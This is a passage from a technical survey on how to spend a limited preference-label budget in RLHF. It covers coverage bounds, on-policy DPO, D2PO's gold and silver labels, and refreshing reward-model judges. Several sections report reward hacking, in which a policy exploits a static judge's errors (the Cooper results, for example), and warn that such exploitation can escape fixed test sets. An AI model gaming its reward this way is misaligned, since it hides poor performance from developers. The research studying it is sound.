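A small mistake by the judge can cause that rise. Under the KL penalty, the best policy multiplies each response's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Raising C's probability from 0.01 to 0.5 multiplies its odds by 99, which takes a reward advantage of $\beta\log 99$, or 0.46 if $\beta=0.1$. With that advantage, C would win 61 per cent of its comparisons. So if the gold source is indifferent, a judge that predicts a win rate of 61 per cent instead of 50 is enough to raise C's probability from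 0.01 to 0.5. Telling 61 from 50 per cent, at two standard errors, takes about 80 comparisons between C and other responses. Getting those comparisons would take about 4,000 labels on the first policy's pairs, but only about 160 on the later policy's.

Gold labels can also come too late. Once the policy produces C with probability 0.99, it nearly always pairs C with itself, so informative pairs are as rare as at the start. The example assumes that C has nothing in common with other responses. Real judges generalise from similar responses, which narrows the gap when similarity is a good guide to quality.

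### How far a judge's errors can grow

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the damage from poor coverage. Let $\hat r$ be the judge's score and $r^*$ the gold reward, both between 0 and 1, and let $\pi_0$ be the policy that wrote the judge's training responses. With the same prompts throughout,

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[\hat r-r^*]\big|\;\le\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_0}\right)^2\right]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[(\hat r-r^*)^2\big]}.$$

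The first factor is a coverage coefficient, which starts at 1 and grows as the policy moves. For response C it is $\sqrt{0.5^2/0.01+0.5^2/0.99}\approx5$. The second factor is the judge's typical error on its own training responses. The judge's average error under the later policy can come very close to this limit. If the judge scores everything correctly except C, which it overrates by 0.5, its typical error at the start is only 0.05, but its average error under the later policy is 0.25.

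The training responses may come from a mixture of policies, and a modest share from the current policy helps a lot. The coefficient for C falls from 5 to 2.1 if a tenth of the responses come from the current policy, and to 1.15 if half do.

The full bound also includes an error from clipping the KL penalty and a sampling error, because developers estimate the policy's reward from a finite number of prompts and responses. Ignoring the KL penalty, the sampling error is about 0.03 at 95 per cent confidence with 10,000 prompts and one response to each. Scoring more responses with the judge reduces the sampling error but not the 0.25.

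Tang and colleagues also derive a rule for dividing a computing budget between prompts and responses. If every response takes the same amount of compute, one response per prompt is best. If processing a new prompt takes eight times as much compute as generating a response, the rule gives $8^{2/3}=4$ responses per prompt. They derive no such rule for the number of gold labels. Their bound shows only that more labels reduce the judge's error on its training responses, and that labeling responses similar to the current policy's reduces the coefficient.

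The bound's numerical value is of little use for whole texts. Like the weights on old gold pairs, the coefficient grows at least exponentially with the KL divergence from $\pi_0$. At a divergence of 5, the coefficient is at least 12, so a typical error of 0.08 is enough to raise the bound to about 1, the largest possible error on this scale.

### What buying labels during training can gain

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple form of on-policy DPO. Each round samples a batch of response pairs from the current policy, collects labels for them and trains on that batch alone. If the batch is large enough, the new policy is closer to the target policy, so its responses cover the target's better and the next batch is more informative.

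They measure coverage by a coefficient $\kappa$, which compares how much the features of responses vary under the target policy and under the starting one. For response C, with its presence as the only feature, $\kappa$ is $0.25/0.0099\approx25$, the same ratio as 50 informative pairs to 2. Let $R$ limit how far the target's parameters lie from the starting policy's, and let $\epsilon$ be the permitted error in those parameters. For the least favourable starting policy, any method that uses only that policy's pairs needs on the order of $\kappa/\epsilon^2$ labels. On-policy DPO needs on the order of

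$$\max\left\{\frac{R^2}{\epsilon^2},\;\kappa\log\frac{R}{\epsilon}\right\}.$$

Poor coverage therefore multiplies the number of labels needed for a given precision only when all the labels are collected at the start. With $\kappa=1{,}000$, $R=4$ and $\epsilon=0.2$, the formulas give 25,000 labels if all are collected at the start and 3,000 if they are collected in three batches. These figures show the scaling and are not forecasts, because the theorem's condition on batch size has a leading constant of about 2,800 before accounting for the number of features.

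The result also requires the new labels to be gold. With silver labels, the policy converges to whatever the judge prefers.

Other work measures regret, which adds up over $T$ labels how far each successive policy falls short of the best one. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, prove a regret bound of order

$$T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)},$$

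where $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty. The average shortfall per label then falls as $T^{-1/(\beta+2)}$. With a penalty near zero, halving it takes four times as many labels; at $\beta=1$ it takes eight times as many. A strong penalty slows learning because it holds the policy close to the reference model. In practice the effect may be slight: they cite values of 0.01 to 0.02 for InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model, at which the bound is almost $\sqrt T$.

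Earlier methods had bounds of order $\sqrt T$ for any penalty, but with a factor that can grow exponentially in $r_{\max}/\beta$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. Li and Yan trace the problem to which responses these methods compare. In their example, only one of three responses is good. An optimistic method favours responses that might be much better than a baseline, which in this example is mostly the good response. If the first pair leaves out the good response, both bad ones might still be much better than the baseline as far as the method can tell. The method then draws both responses in each new pair from a policy that favours the bad two, so it keeps comparing them with each other. With a probability of at least 16 per cent, this continues for $\tfrac12e^{r_{\max}/\beta}$ labels, about 11,000 when $r_{\max}/\beta=10$.

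Comparing every new response with one from a fixed reference policy can also waste labels, because the new response soon wins almost every time. Li and Yan's method instead compares a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy. Their proof covers a single prompt with a fixed list of possible responses. The bound grows with the length of this list, which for a language model includes every possible text. They leave open whether a faster rate is possible.

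Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add a bonus for pairs unlike those already labelled. If $\psi$ is the difference between two responses' feature vectors, the bonus is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\psi^\top V^{-1}\psi},\qquad V=\lambda I+\sum_{\text{past pairs}}\psi_s\psi_s^\top .$$

With one feature and $\lambda=1$, this is 0.58 after two comparisons involving C and 0.14 after fifty. Including the bonus in the training objective keeps the policy from abandoning a response after only a few comparisons.

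They prove that regret grows as $d\sqrt T$ with $d$ features, and as $\sqrt{dT/\mu}$ if every new batch covers all directions in feature space to at least a degree $\mu$. They present the second bound as tighter, but as stated it can improve on the first only by logarithmic factors. Their features have length at most 1, so $\mu$ is at most $1/d$ and $\sqrt{dT/\mu}$ is at least $d\sqrt T$.

The experiments modestly support the bonus. After three rounds with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and a reward model as annotator, the win rate on held-out prompts was 74.1 per cent with the bonus and 72.5 per cent for DPO without it. Zhang and colleagues also compared two ways of forming pairs. The final average reward was 0.21 when both responses came from the current policy, but −2.63 when one came from the previous policy and the other from the initial model, which is consistent with Li and Yan's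 warning about a fixed reference.

### Mixing old pairs with new ones

Developers rarely start without any preference data. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment*, train on existing labelled pairs and new on-policy ones together, with an added term that encourages unfamiliar responses. The existing pairs reduce what the new labels have to explore. For a reward that is linear in $d$ known features, the shortfall after $T$ new labels is of order

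$$\sqrt{\frac{d\,d_h}{T}},$$

where $d_h$ is the number of directions in feature space that the existing pairs cover poorly. Using either kind of data alone, no method can guarantee better than order $\sqrt{d^2/T}$, with $T$ then counting labels of that kind. If the existing pairs leave 25 of 100 directions uncovered, the hybrid method needs about a quarter as many new labels as the purely online limit.

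This comparison omits a factor of $r_{\max}e^{2r_{\max}}$ in the hybrid bound, which is about 1,200 when rewards range up to 3. It also treats existing labels as free, although the initial batch counts against a preference budget. Bose and colleagues include those labels in the total in their experiment, a synthetic problem with 500 possible responses. They found that 500 initial labels followed by on-policy ones gave a better policy than the same total of either kind alone. The initial pairs can be useful without including the best response, because comparisons among mediocre responses can still rule out directions.

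### How many rounds are enough

A few well-placed batches of labels can work nearly as well as updating after every label. In a batched bandit problem, a learner chooses a whole batch before seeing feedback on any of it. Kim and colleagues show that two batches are enough if half the pairs in each come from a distribution designed to cover every direction in feature space. In the notation of the preference budget, these are an initial batch and one gold round. With ordinary on-policy sampling, the number of batches needed grows only with the logarithm of the required precision. Under a further assumption about how coverage improves, batches can shrink after the large first one, which makes up for poor coverage, until a larger final batch is needed to settle fine differences.

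A different approach lets the data decide when to buy. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use lazy updates. Their algorithm collects unlabelled pairs until a measure of their combined information, the determinant of a matrix like $V$ above, has grown by a factor of $1+c$. It then selects the most informative pairs, buys all their labels in parallel and updates the reward estimate. The regret bound rises by a factor of only $\sqrt{1+c}$, and the number of batches is at most about

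$$\frac{d}{\log(1+c)}\log\left(1+\frac{T}{d}\right),$$

when the features are scaled suitably. With 10 features, 10,000 candidate pairs and $c=1$, that is about 100 batches, for a regret bound 41 per cent higher. With 512 features, the number that Zhang and colleagues used for their language model, the limit is about 2,200 batches, or fewer than five pairs in each. The theorem therefore promises little for a language model, although the actual number of batches could be much lower. The experiment of Schlaginhaufen and colleagues was much simpler: balancing a pole on a cart, with labels computed from the known reward. Lazy updates with selected pairs matched training on the true reward and needed far fewer labels than querying every round.

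These round counts depend on the reward being linear in features known in advance. A language model learns its features, and they change during training. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by taking features from a frozen copy of the model, but if those features miss some aspect of quality, a response can look well covered when it is not. The two-batch design also has to optimise over every possible response to each prompt, which is impossible for free text. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues assume a procedure that finds a near-optimal policy for any reward, and they run it for every pair they collect. Coverage matters even without these assumptions, because when a policy changes what it writes, it also changes which comparisons a developer can buy.

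There are also good reasons to avoid many small rounds, although experiments with simulated annotators have found gains from continuous collection. A batch of 100 pairs from the first policy has about a one-in-seven chance of containing no comparison between C and another response. If it contains two, and C would win 61 per cent of such comparisons in the long run, both labels will still go against C 15 per cent of the time. If they do, training on that batch alone would make the policy produce C less often, and the next batch would probably contain nothing to correct the mistake. Keeping earlier labels reduces the noise but doesn't bring back responses that the policy has stopped producing.

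Each round also requires retraining the judge and checking it on gold labels held back from training. If a developer holds back 20 labels from a round of 100, the measured accuracy of a judge that is right 80 per cent of the time has a standard error of 9 percentage points. Human annotators also add a delay. The developer must either pause policy training until each weekly delivery or continue training against the old judge, in which case the new labels will be for outputs from an earlier version of the policy.

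## Experiments with a known reward: gold and silver labels alternated during training

In one D2PO experiment, Singhal and colleagues collected only two gold labels in each of 2,000 rounds, while a judge supplied 16 silver labels for every gold one. On four of their five tasks, the gold labels came from a formula, so they could score any response exactly and for free. This let them measure how much the policy gained from silver labels and how often the judge was wrong.

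They hypothesised that a model trained on few labels learns to recognise better responses sooner than it learns to write them. If so, a gold label is more useful when it also trains a judge, because the judge can then label many more pairs for the policy.

### One cycle of the algorithm

The judge and the policy both start by training on about 1,600 gold-labelled pairs collected beforehand. After that, the algorithm repeats the following cycle.

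1. The policy writes two responses to a prompt.
2. The judge, a reward model, scores both, and the response with the higher score counts as the preferred one. This is the silver label.
3. The policy takes a DPO step on the pair, and the pair joins a pool of candidates.
4. After $N/T_P$ silver pairs, a gold round begins. The algorithm picks the $P/T_P$ pairs in the pool on which the judge's two scores are closest, and the gold source labels them.
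5. The judge trains on these gold labels with the Bradley–Terry loss.
6. The policy takes a DPO step on the same gold labels, and the algorithm empties the pool.

Here $N$ is the total number of silver pairs, and $P$ counts only the gold labels collected after the start. The judge never trains on its own labels. By default, the code that Singhal and colleagues released trains the judge on each gold batch four times.

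Step 4 uses the gold labels on the pairs where the judge is least confident. On Word Collector, for example, it picks 2 pairs out of 32. Picking pairs at random generally worked about as well, and on one task it worked better. The rule could do worse with human annotators, because a formula labels pairs correctly however close the two responses are, but human labels on the pairs this rule picks may be mostly noise.

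Singhal and colleagues compared D2PO with methods that each omit part of this cycle. On-policy DPO with a static judge omits the gold rounds. Gold-only training omits the judge, so the gold source labels every pair. Ordinary DPO omits more of the cycle and uses only pairs collected before policy training. Within each task, every method had the same total number of gold labels, and those with a static judge got all of theirs at the start.

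### The tasks and their schedules

Word Collector gives a 50-word response one point for each of 30 common words it contains. Unique Nouns counts the different nouns in a response of 50 tokens. Contrastive Distillation rewards text to which a language model with 1.3 billion parameters assigns a high probability and one with 125 million assigns a low probability. In Math Expressions, the model must solve an arithmetic expression step by step, and it loses points for every edit needed to turn its response into the one correct solution, so a perfect response scores zero. The last task is ordinary chat, based on the preference dataset UltraFeedback. Singhal and colleagues ran it once with GPT-4's ratings from 1 to 5 as the gold source and once with EurusRM's scores.

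The schedules varied widely between tasks. The last column of the table adds the initial 1,600 labels to the gold total.

| Task | Gold labels per round | Silver labels per round | Gold rounds | Gold labels bought during training | Silver per gold label | Silver per gold label, with initial labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word Collector | 2 | 32 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 16 | 11.4 |
| Unique Nouns | 4 | 64 | 250 | 1,000 | 16 | 6.2 |
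| Contrastive Distillation | 5 | 160 | 400 | 2,000 | 32 | 17.8 |
| Math Expressions | 10 | 160 | 200 | 2,000 | 16 | 8.9 |
| Chat, GPT-4 | 100 | 1,280 | 5 | 500 | 12.8 | 3.0 |
| Chat, EurusRM | 10 | 160 | 300 | 3,000 | 16 | 10.4 |

The differences between rows can't be attributed to the schedule, because the task changes too. Singhal and colleagues expected a large number of rounds to help, but they did not vary the number systematically on any one task. They mention that chat results were similar with 10 gold labels per 160 silver ones and with 100 per 1,280, but give no figures. If this holds, 5 rounds did about as well as 50 would with the same 500 gold labels, which would make it easier to schedule human annotators.

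The models were small even for 2024, with policies of 125 million parameters on three of the tasks, 1.3 billion on Math Expressions and 7 billion on chat. The four formulas also reward only what they count. One response that scored 40 on Unique Nouns is little more than a string of nouns, and high-scoring Word Collector responses repeat stock phrases to the end. These tasks show how quickly labels can steer a small model towards a target, but they are a poor guide to the quality of its writing.

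### How many gold labels the silver ones replaced

The clearest results concern when gold labels are collected. With 50,000 gold labels, all collected before policy training, the Word Collector policy scored 7.8 with a static judge and 6.9 with ordinary DPO. Gold-only training scored 16.2, about twice as high, with about a ninth as many labels (1,600 at the start and 4,000 during training). It used no silver labels, so the most likely explanation for its higher score is coverage. A policy that rarely uses most of the 30 words cannot produce pairs that show how much reward a response with many of them earns.

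The evidence on silver labels is less clear. Singhal and colleagues report that D2PO reached a Word Collector score of about 35 with 100 gold labels, while gold-only training needed 300, but the highest possible score on that task is 30. The best gold-only score they list for it is 16.2, and their sample responses score between 6 and 18. The first version of the paper contains the same sentence. A score of 35 would fit Unique Nouns, where sample responses score up to 40 and a static judge with 50,000 labels reached 33.2, so the sentence may name the wrong task. The threefold reduction in gold labels may well be real, but it is safer not to attribute it to Word Collector.

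Both tasks used 16 silver labels per gold label, so the same calculation applies to both. By the time D2PO had used 100 gold labels, it had also used about 1,600 silver ones. Gold-only training needed 300 gold labels, so every eight silver labels replaced one gold label. However, both methods had also started with 1,600 gold labels. Including those, D2PO used 1,700 gold labels and gold-only training used 1,900, a reduction of about a tenth rather than two thirds. Singhal and colleagues found that starting this way did not change how the methods compared, so a developer who already has such labels, or can do without them, could reduce the number of new gold labels by closer to two thirds.

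The threefold figure also applies only to a single early point in training. Over whole runs, D2PO ended with a higher reward than gold-only training on Word Collector and Contrastive Distillation. It reached the maximum sooner on Unique Nouns but had no clear advantage on Math Expressions. This last result fits the hypothesis behind the method, because judging solutions to these expressions is not much easier than solving them. Each expression has only one correct solution, and a judge can hardly tell which of two attempts is closer to it without being able to do the arithmetic.

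Some of D2PO's advantage comes from giving the policy more training examples. Gold-only training went over each batch of labels four times, so its 4,000 Word Collector labels gave it 16,000 examples, while D2PO's policy had 64,000 silver examples. D2PO also had four times as many examples on Unique Nouns and Math Expressions, and eight times as many on Contrastive Distillation. The amounts were much closer when D2PO had 100 gold labels and gold-only training had 300, at about 1,700 and 1,200 examples respectively. The policies may therefore have needed a similar amount of training to get that far, and most of D2PO's came from silver-labeled pairs.

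The policy's KL divergence from its starting point was of the same order of magnitude under both methods, so the extra training did not simply let the policy drift further.

### Going over gold labels again

A developer can also get more training from the same gold labels by reusing them. Singhal and colleagues tried this for gold-only training on Word Collector with 4,000 labels. One pass over each batch gave a reward of 12.1, two gave 14.9 and four gave 16.2. With eight passes the reward fell to 12.3. Sixteen passes gave the policy as many training examples as D2PO had, but the reward fell to 2.1. On chat, two passes worked better than four.

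They also tried mixing older gold pairs into each new batch. The best version scored 14.5, and drawing on a longer stretch of past pairs gave worse results, as expected if pairs become less useful as the policy moves away from the responses in them.

Reusing gold labels therefore helps up to a point and requires no new labels, so silver labels should be compared with gold-only training with four passes, as Singhal and colleagues did. Allowing only one pass would have overstated the benefit of silver labels. Unlike reuse, silver labels add fresh pairs. D2PO trained stably on 64,000 different examples, whereas training on 64,000 examples repeated from the same few thousand ruined the policy.

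The benefit of reusing labels seems to depend on whether they train a reward model or a policy. Gao and colleagues found that four passes over the same labels did not improve a reward model, but here four passes raised the policy's reward by a third. A cautious schedule would reuse gold labels a few times when training the policy and put any further effort into new pairs.

### Results on chat

With GPT-4 as the gold source and a limit of 500 labels, D2PO raised the gold reward more than the other methods. The published curve is a moving average over 50 ratings gathered during training, so it is noisier than a test on held-out prompts. Singhal and colleagues tested the run with EurusRM on 200 held-out prompts, and D2PO again outperformed gold-only training. They describe both results as initial evidence.

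An outside test, AlpacaEval 2, did not confirm this. It measures how often a judge from the GPT-4 family prefers a model's responses to those of GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for length. The starting policy won 7.34 per cent of the time, and training with a static judge raised this to 8.10. With GPT-4's ratings as the gold source, gold-only training scored 6.37 and D2PO scored 8.26. With EurusRM as the gold source, gold-only training did better, scoring 10.43 against D2PO's 6.34.

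Singhal and colleagues write that performance at least does not degrade, but two of these policies scored about a point lower than the one they started from. On AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, a win rate of 7 per cent has a standard error of roughly 0.9 points, so a drop of that size may be chance. The table's only clear difference between the two methods is gold-only training's 10.43 against D2PO's 6.34, which is about three standard errors and so less likely to be chance.

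There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. First, EurusRM's preferences differ from AlpacaEval's, so a policy that scored higher on EurusRM, its gold source, could still do worse on AlpacaEval. Second, Singhal and colleagues chose the gold-only checkpoint with the highest gold reward but selected the D2PO checkpoint using the judge's own score, which they found tracked the gold reward well. Still, the known-reward tasks do not reveal this kind of failure, because the same reward both trains and grades the policy.

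### How accurate the judge stays

The static judge whose agreement with the gold source fell to about 50 per cent had been trained on 50,000 labels, so a shortage of data was not its main problem. Its accuracy declined most on Word Collector and Math Expressions. D2PO's refreshed judge had far fewer labels, but its accuracy stayed above chance and rose on some tasks during training. With EurusRM, the refreshed judge was also better than the static one early in training, but by a smaller margin.

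*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a reason why collecting more labels at the start does not help. A reward model usually can't represent the gold reward exactly, so training it involves trading accuracy on some responses for accuracy on others. The best compromise for the responses in the training data is no longer the best once the policy produces different ones, and even unlimited labels on the old responses would not fix this. This problem is in addition to poor coverage.

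Surprisingly few new labels are enough to change the judge's accuracy. Singhal and colleagues took pairs from the first sixteenth of a D2PO run, trained judges on 5 or 50 of them, and measured accuracy on 250 pairs from the next sixteenth. They repeated this with five random samples of training pairs. As judges, they tried both the reward model and a separate DPO model that ranks responses by its implicit reward.

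| Judge and new gold labels | Word Collector | Contrastive Distillation | Unique Nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, none | 57% | 53% | 48% |
| Reward model, 5 | 59.5% | 57% | 56% |
| Reward model, 50 | 60% | 55% | 56% |
| DPO model, none, 5 or 50 | 56% | 44% | 41% |

A test on 250 pairs has a standard error of about 3 points, so only the jump on Unique Nouns is clearly more than noise. Five labels raised the reward model's accuracy on that task from no better than chance to 56 per cent, and another 45 brought no further gain. Perhaps the judge began with a mistaken preference that a few examples can correct, while distinguishing finer differences in quality takes many more. That would favour small, frequent rounds. The DPO model's accuracy did not change, although the two kinds of judge performed about equally well in full D2PO runs.

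The judges' accuracies are low. By the earlier variance formula, labels that agree with the gold source 57 per cent of the time increase the effective number of gold labels in an evaluation by only 2 per cent. Labels from judges like these were still good enough to train a policy, which is consistent with the theory.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reports that judges that were accurate on a standard dataset but not on the policy's own responses worked poorly for training and tended to cause reward hacking, in which the policy exploits the judge's errors. The gain in reward depended strongly on how widely a judge's scores varied across the policy's responses, and accuracy alone did not predict it. If all the responses get nearly the same score, the policy has little to learn from, even when the judge ranks them correctly.

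That finding comes from policy-gradient training, which includes PPO. DPO uses only the order of two scores, so its labels are equally strong whether the judge's scores are close together or far apart. This may partly explain why silver labels in D2PO worked better with DPO than with PPO. Even with a static judge and 50,000 labels, on-policy DPO beat PPO on all four formula tasks. On Unique Nouns, for example, it scored 33.2 to PPO's 24.9.

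### Whether the policy can judge for itself

Letting the policy rank its own responses would save the memory and computing time that a separate judge takes. Singhal and colleagues tried this with the policy's implicit DPO reward, but training failed to converge on Unique Nouns and Math Expressions and did poorly on Word Collector. They attribute this to the policy's mistakes feeding back into its judgments. Consistent with that explanation, the policy's implicit reward was often less accurate than the separate judge.

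On Contrastive Distillation, however, the policy was the best judge. The gold reward for this task is a difference between two models' log-probabilities, the same form as the implicit reward, which may have given the policy an advantage. Singhal and colleagues add that training on this task failed with a smaller share of gold labels. This failure is one of the few hints about how high the silver-to-gold ratio can go, but they do not report the share at which it occurred.

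Later evidence also favours a separate judge. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) reports that the methods its team tried without a reward model were not competitive. Research on self-rewarding models pursues the same goal by prompting models to rate their own responses.

### Refreshing the judge at every step

Work since D2PO has focused on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Gold labels are then free, so these experiments provide little evidence about how to spend a limited label budget, but they do show how much refreshing the judge helps.

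*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trained language models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to solve mathematical problems. The judge is given the correct answer and scores each response for correctness. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several responses to each problem (16 here) and reinforces those that score above the group's average. After each policy update, the judge gets a new training pair for each problem, made up of a response that a rule-based checker has passed and a version of it that a language model has altered to give a wrong answer.

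On a benchmark, 96 per cent of the responses the checker passed were correct, but it passed only 63 per cent of the correct responses because it often failed to recognise an answer in an unusual format. *Cooper* therefore uses the checker to choose positive examples for the judge, and uses the judge to score the policy's responses.

The 1.5-billion-parameter policy's average accuracy over five benchmarks fell from 54.93 to 38.91 per cent with a static judge but rose to 58.02 with the refreshed judge. The smaller model's accuracy fell from 38.50 to 24.80 with the static judge and rose to 42.69 with the refreshed one. Around step 120, the static judge's average score rose sharply to almost 1.0 while accuracy on one of the benchmarks collapsed, so the policy had evidently found responses that the judge scored too highly. The refreshed judge's average score stayed near 0.5.

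The static judge was right 89 per cent of the time on its own benchmark. Refreshing the judge barely improved this general accuracy, which stayed around 89.7 per cent throughout training. Refreshing presumably corrected the judge on the particular responses that the policy had begun to exploit, which were not in the benchmark. A developer who monitors a judge only on a fixed test set could miss this kind of exploitation.

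Training on the gold source alone, a rule-based checker, gave 57.48 per cent. Adding the refreshed judge raised this by only half a point, which could be noise. The main lesson from *Cooper* is that training with a static judge can give much worse results than training with a refreshed one, in this case by 19 points.

A static judge does not always fail, though. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a check against the answer key showed that a fixed judge remained well calibrated as the answers of a 1.7-billion-parameter policy changed during training. Its average score never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. Each run used only 25,600 answers, compared with 1.6 million in *Cooper* (ten passes over 10,000 problems, with 16 responses per problem in each pass). This judge may have been harder to exploit, or the policy may have had too little time to find its weak points.

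The same experiment suggests a limit on what any judge can contribute. In 57 per cent of the groups of eight answers, the answers were either all correct or all incorrect, so the policy could learn almost nothing from the judge's ranking. Gold labels would be largely wasted on such groups too.

### Fewer rounds, and rounds that go wrong

*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) trains a policy on multi-step tasks in only three large rounds. A judge learns from the policy's attempts, whose success is known, to predict which steps lead to success. The policy then trains against this judge by on-policy DPO. In the first round, the success rate rose over 400 training steps and then levelled off, and the next round started with a new judge trained on the improved policy's attempts. A developer could reasonably wait for such a plateau before buying the next batch of gold labels, although detecting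 it also takes some gold labels.

Even a large round can have too few labels. When the judge had learned from only 10,000 attempts, its score kept rising while the success rate peaked and then fell. The paper lists two possible causes: the judge had too few attempts to generalise from, or the policy had moved too far from the attempts the judge had seen. Collecting more labels in the same round addresses the first, and running another round addresses the second.

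Refreshing the judge often can also do harm. In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026), a judge trained on the policy's new responses without safeguards soon fell to near-chance accuracy, and the policy ended up worse than with a frozen judge. Either of two techniques for balancing the updates stabilised training, and using both worked best. One likely reason for the collapse is that the mix of right and wrong responses changes as the policy improves, so the judge can do well on recent data by scoring almost everything alike. Preference pairs would avoid this problem because every pair has one winner and one loser. This may help explain why D2PO's judge remained stable through up to 2,000 rounds without balancing.

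The order of operations within a round can also matter. D2PO's judge labels a batch before learning from gold labels, so its silver labels always come from a judge that is one round out of date. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) instead trains the judge at each iteration on the part of the data that has human feedback, using the policy's current outputs, before the judge scores the rest. The difference is slight with rounds as small as D2PO's, but with five rounds of 1,280 silver labels, the last label in a round comes from a judge that has not trained on any of the policy's previous 1,279 pairs.

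*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (2025) updates a judge of individual reasoning steps from the policy's own responses, with gold labels only for whether the final answer is right. Collecting labels for every step during training would be prohibitively expensive. The method saves money by using a cheaper kind of gold label, but it requires tasks whose outcome someone can check.

### Refreshing a judge without new gold labels

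Because refreshing the judge matters so much, several groups have tried to do it without buying new labels. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) adapts a judge trained on old preference pairs to the current policy's unlabelled responses. The aim is for the judge to apply what it learned from the old responses to the new ones. During PPO training, the true reward rose faster with the adapted judge than with a static one, and the policy also did better on a separate evaluation set.

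Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, generate the judge's training labels from the policy's own answers. After each round of policy training, they have the policies from before and after the round answer the same prompts, then train the judge to score the newer answers higher. Training has presumably improved the policy, so its newer answers should usually be better. They discard a pair if the old judge scores the older answer clearly higher. They also keep only the policy checkpoint that improves most on its predecessor, according to the judge's scores.

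An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained this way scored 54.1 per cent on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 47.2 after three rounds of DPO without updates to the judge and 23.1 for the starting model. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult technical questions, the gain over repeated DPO was smaller, from 34.7 to 38.4. The new model's answers on AlpacaEval were also longer, averaging 2,177 characters against 1,930, though the AlpacaEval score adjusts for length.

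Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, use the judge's own scores to choose its training examples. The judge learns to predict the average score of the current policy's responses to a prompt. Responses that score well above this average become positive examples, and those well below it become negative ones. Early in training, the method leaves out responses near the average. The judge trains on these examples to push the two groups further apart. The judge's average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 76.0 to 77.3 per cent, and the policy's score on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 51.68 to 54.24.

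Both methods improve benchmark results, but neither gives the judge new information from the gold source. If the policy has learned to exploit an error in the judge, its newer responses will exploit that error more, and the labels in *Mutual-Taught* will train the judge to score them even higher. In the method of Wang and colleagues, a response that the judge overrates becomes a positive example. The filters don't prevent this, because they rely on the same judge. They remove pairs on which it is unsure or disagrees, but keep those on which it is confidently wrong. Such methods can make an accurate judge more consistent on new responses. To check whether the judge is still accurate, a developer needs at least a few gold labels on the policy's current responses. In D2PO, as few as five were enough to correct a judge on one task.

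## Experiments with simulated annotators: one round, several rounds or continuous collection

Measuring how much an extra round of gold labels helps requires training the same policy several times under different labeling schedules, with thousands of labels for each run and more to grade the results. Buying these labels from human annotators would be very expensive, so most such experiments use a large reward model as a simulated annotator. It can label any number of pairs immediately, and researchers also use its scores to grade the finished policy.

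### One round

Gao and colleagues established the design for experiments with simulated annotators. Their gold model was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. They used its scores to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these pairs and tested them on the other 10,000.

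Those reward models did little better than chance with fewer than roughly 2,000 labels, which matters for any schedule with many rounds. Ten rounds of 1,000 labels would keep every judge below that threshold unless each new judge also trained on the earlier labels. Larger judges learned faster above the threshold but did not need noticeably fewer labels to reach it, although Gao and colleagues add that other experiments at OpenAI contradicted this.

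Aouad and colleagues' simulated annotator was perfectly consistent, which people are not, so they also tried random labels, drawn with the probabilities that the Bradley–Terry model gives. About a third of these labels (33.6 per cent) differed from the consistent ones, yet the gold score grew with the number of labels in much the same way. Simple randomness in the labels doesn't seem to change the basic pattern. However, their results cover only a single round, because all the pairs came from one fixed policy, and they selected or reweighted its responses without training it further.

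### A prediction for several rounds

Gao and colleagues did not run several rounds, but they used their formula to predict the effect. In one round of reinforcement learning, a policy that moves a distance $d$ from its starting point gains $d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$ in gold score, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence. Suppose the developer divides this distance into $k$ equal rounds and trains a new judge on the current policy's responses before each. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is

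$$k\cdot\frac dk\left(\alpha-\beta\log\frac dk\right)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)+\beta d\log k.$$

Using $k$ rounds adds $\beta d\log k$ to the result of a single round. This is $0.69\beta d$ for two rounds, $1.39\beta d$ for four and $2.08\beta d$ for eight, so each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount.

If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same, every judge is as good on its own round's responses as the first judge was on the initial ones. That would normally take about as many new labels in each round as in the first. The formula therefore compares one batch of labels with $k$ batches of the same size, and does not predict what happens when a developer divides a fixed budget among the rounds. It also fails for large $k$, because it implies that running every round to its own peak would multiply the total gain by $k$, without limit. Gao and colleagues say that it can hold only up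 to some maximum number of rounds.

### Labels at the start or throughout training

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) ran an early test of when to collect labels, using video games and simulated robots. They trained a reward model on comparisons between clips of one to two seconds, and trained the policy on the reward model's scores. To test individual parts of the method, they replaced human labels with labels computed from each task's known reward, using 700 for a robot task and about 5,500 for an Atari game.

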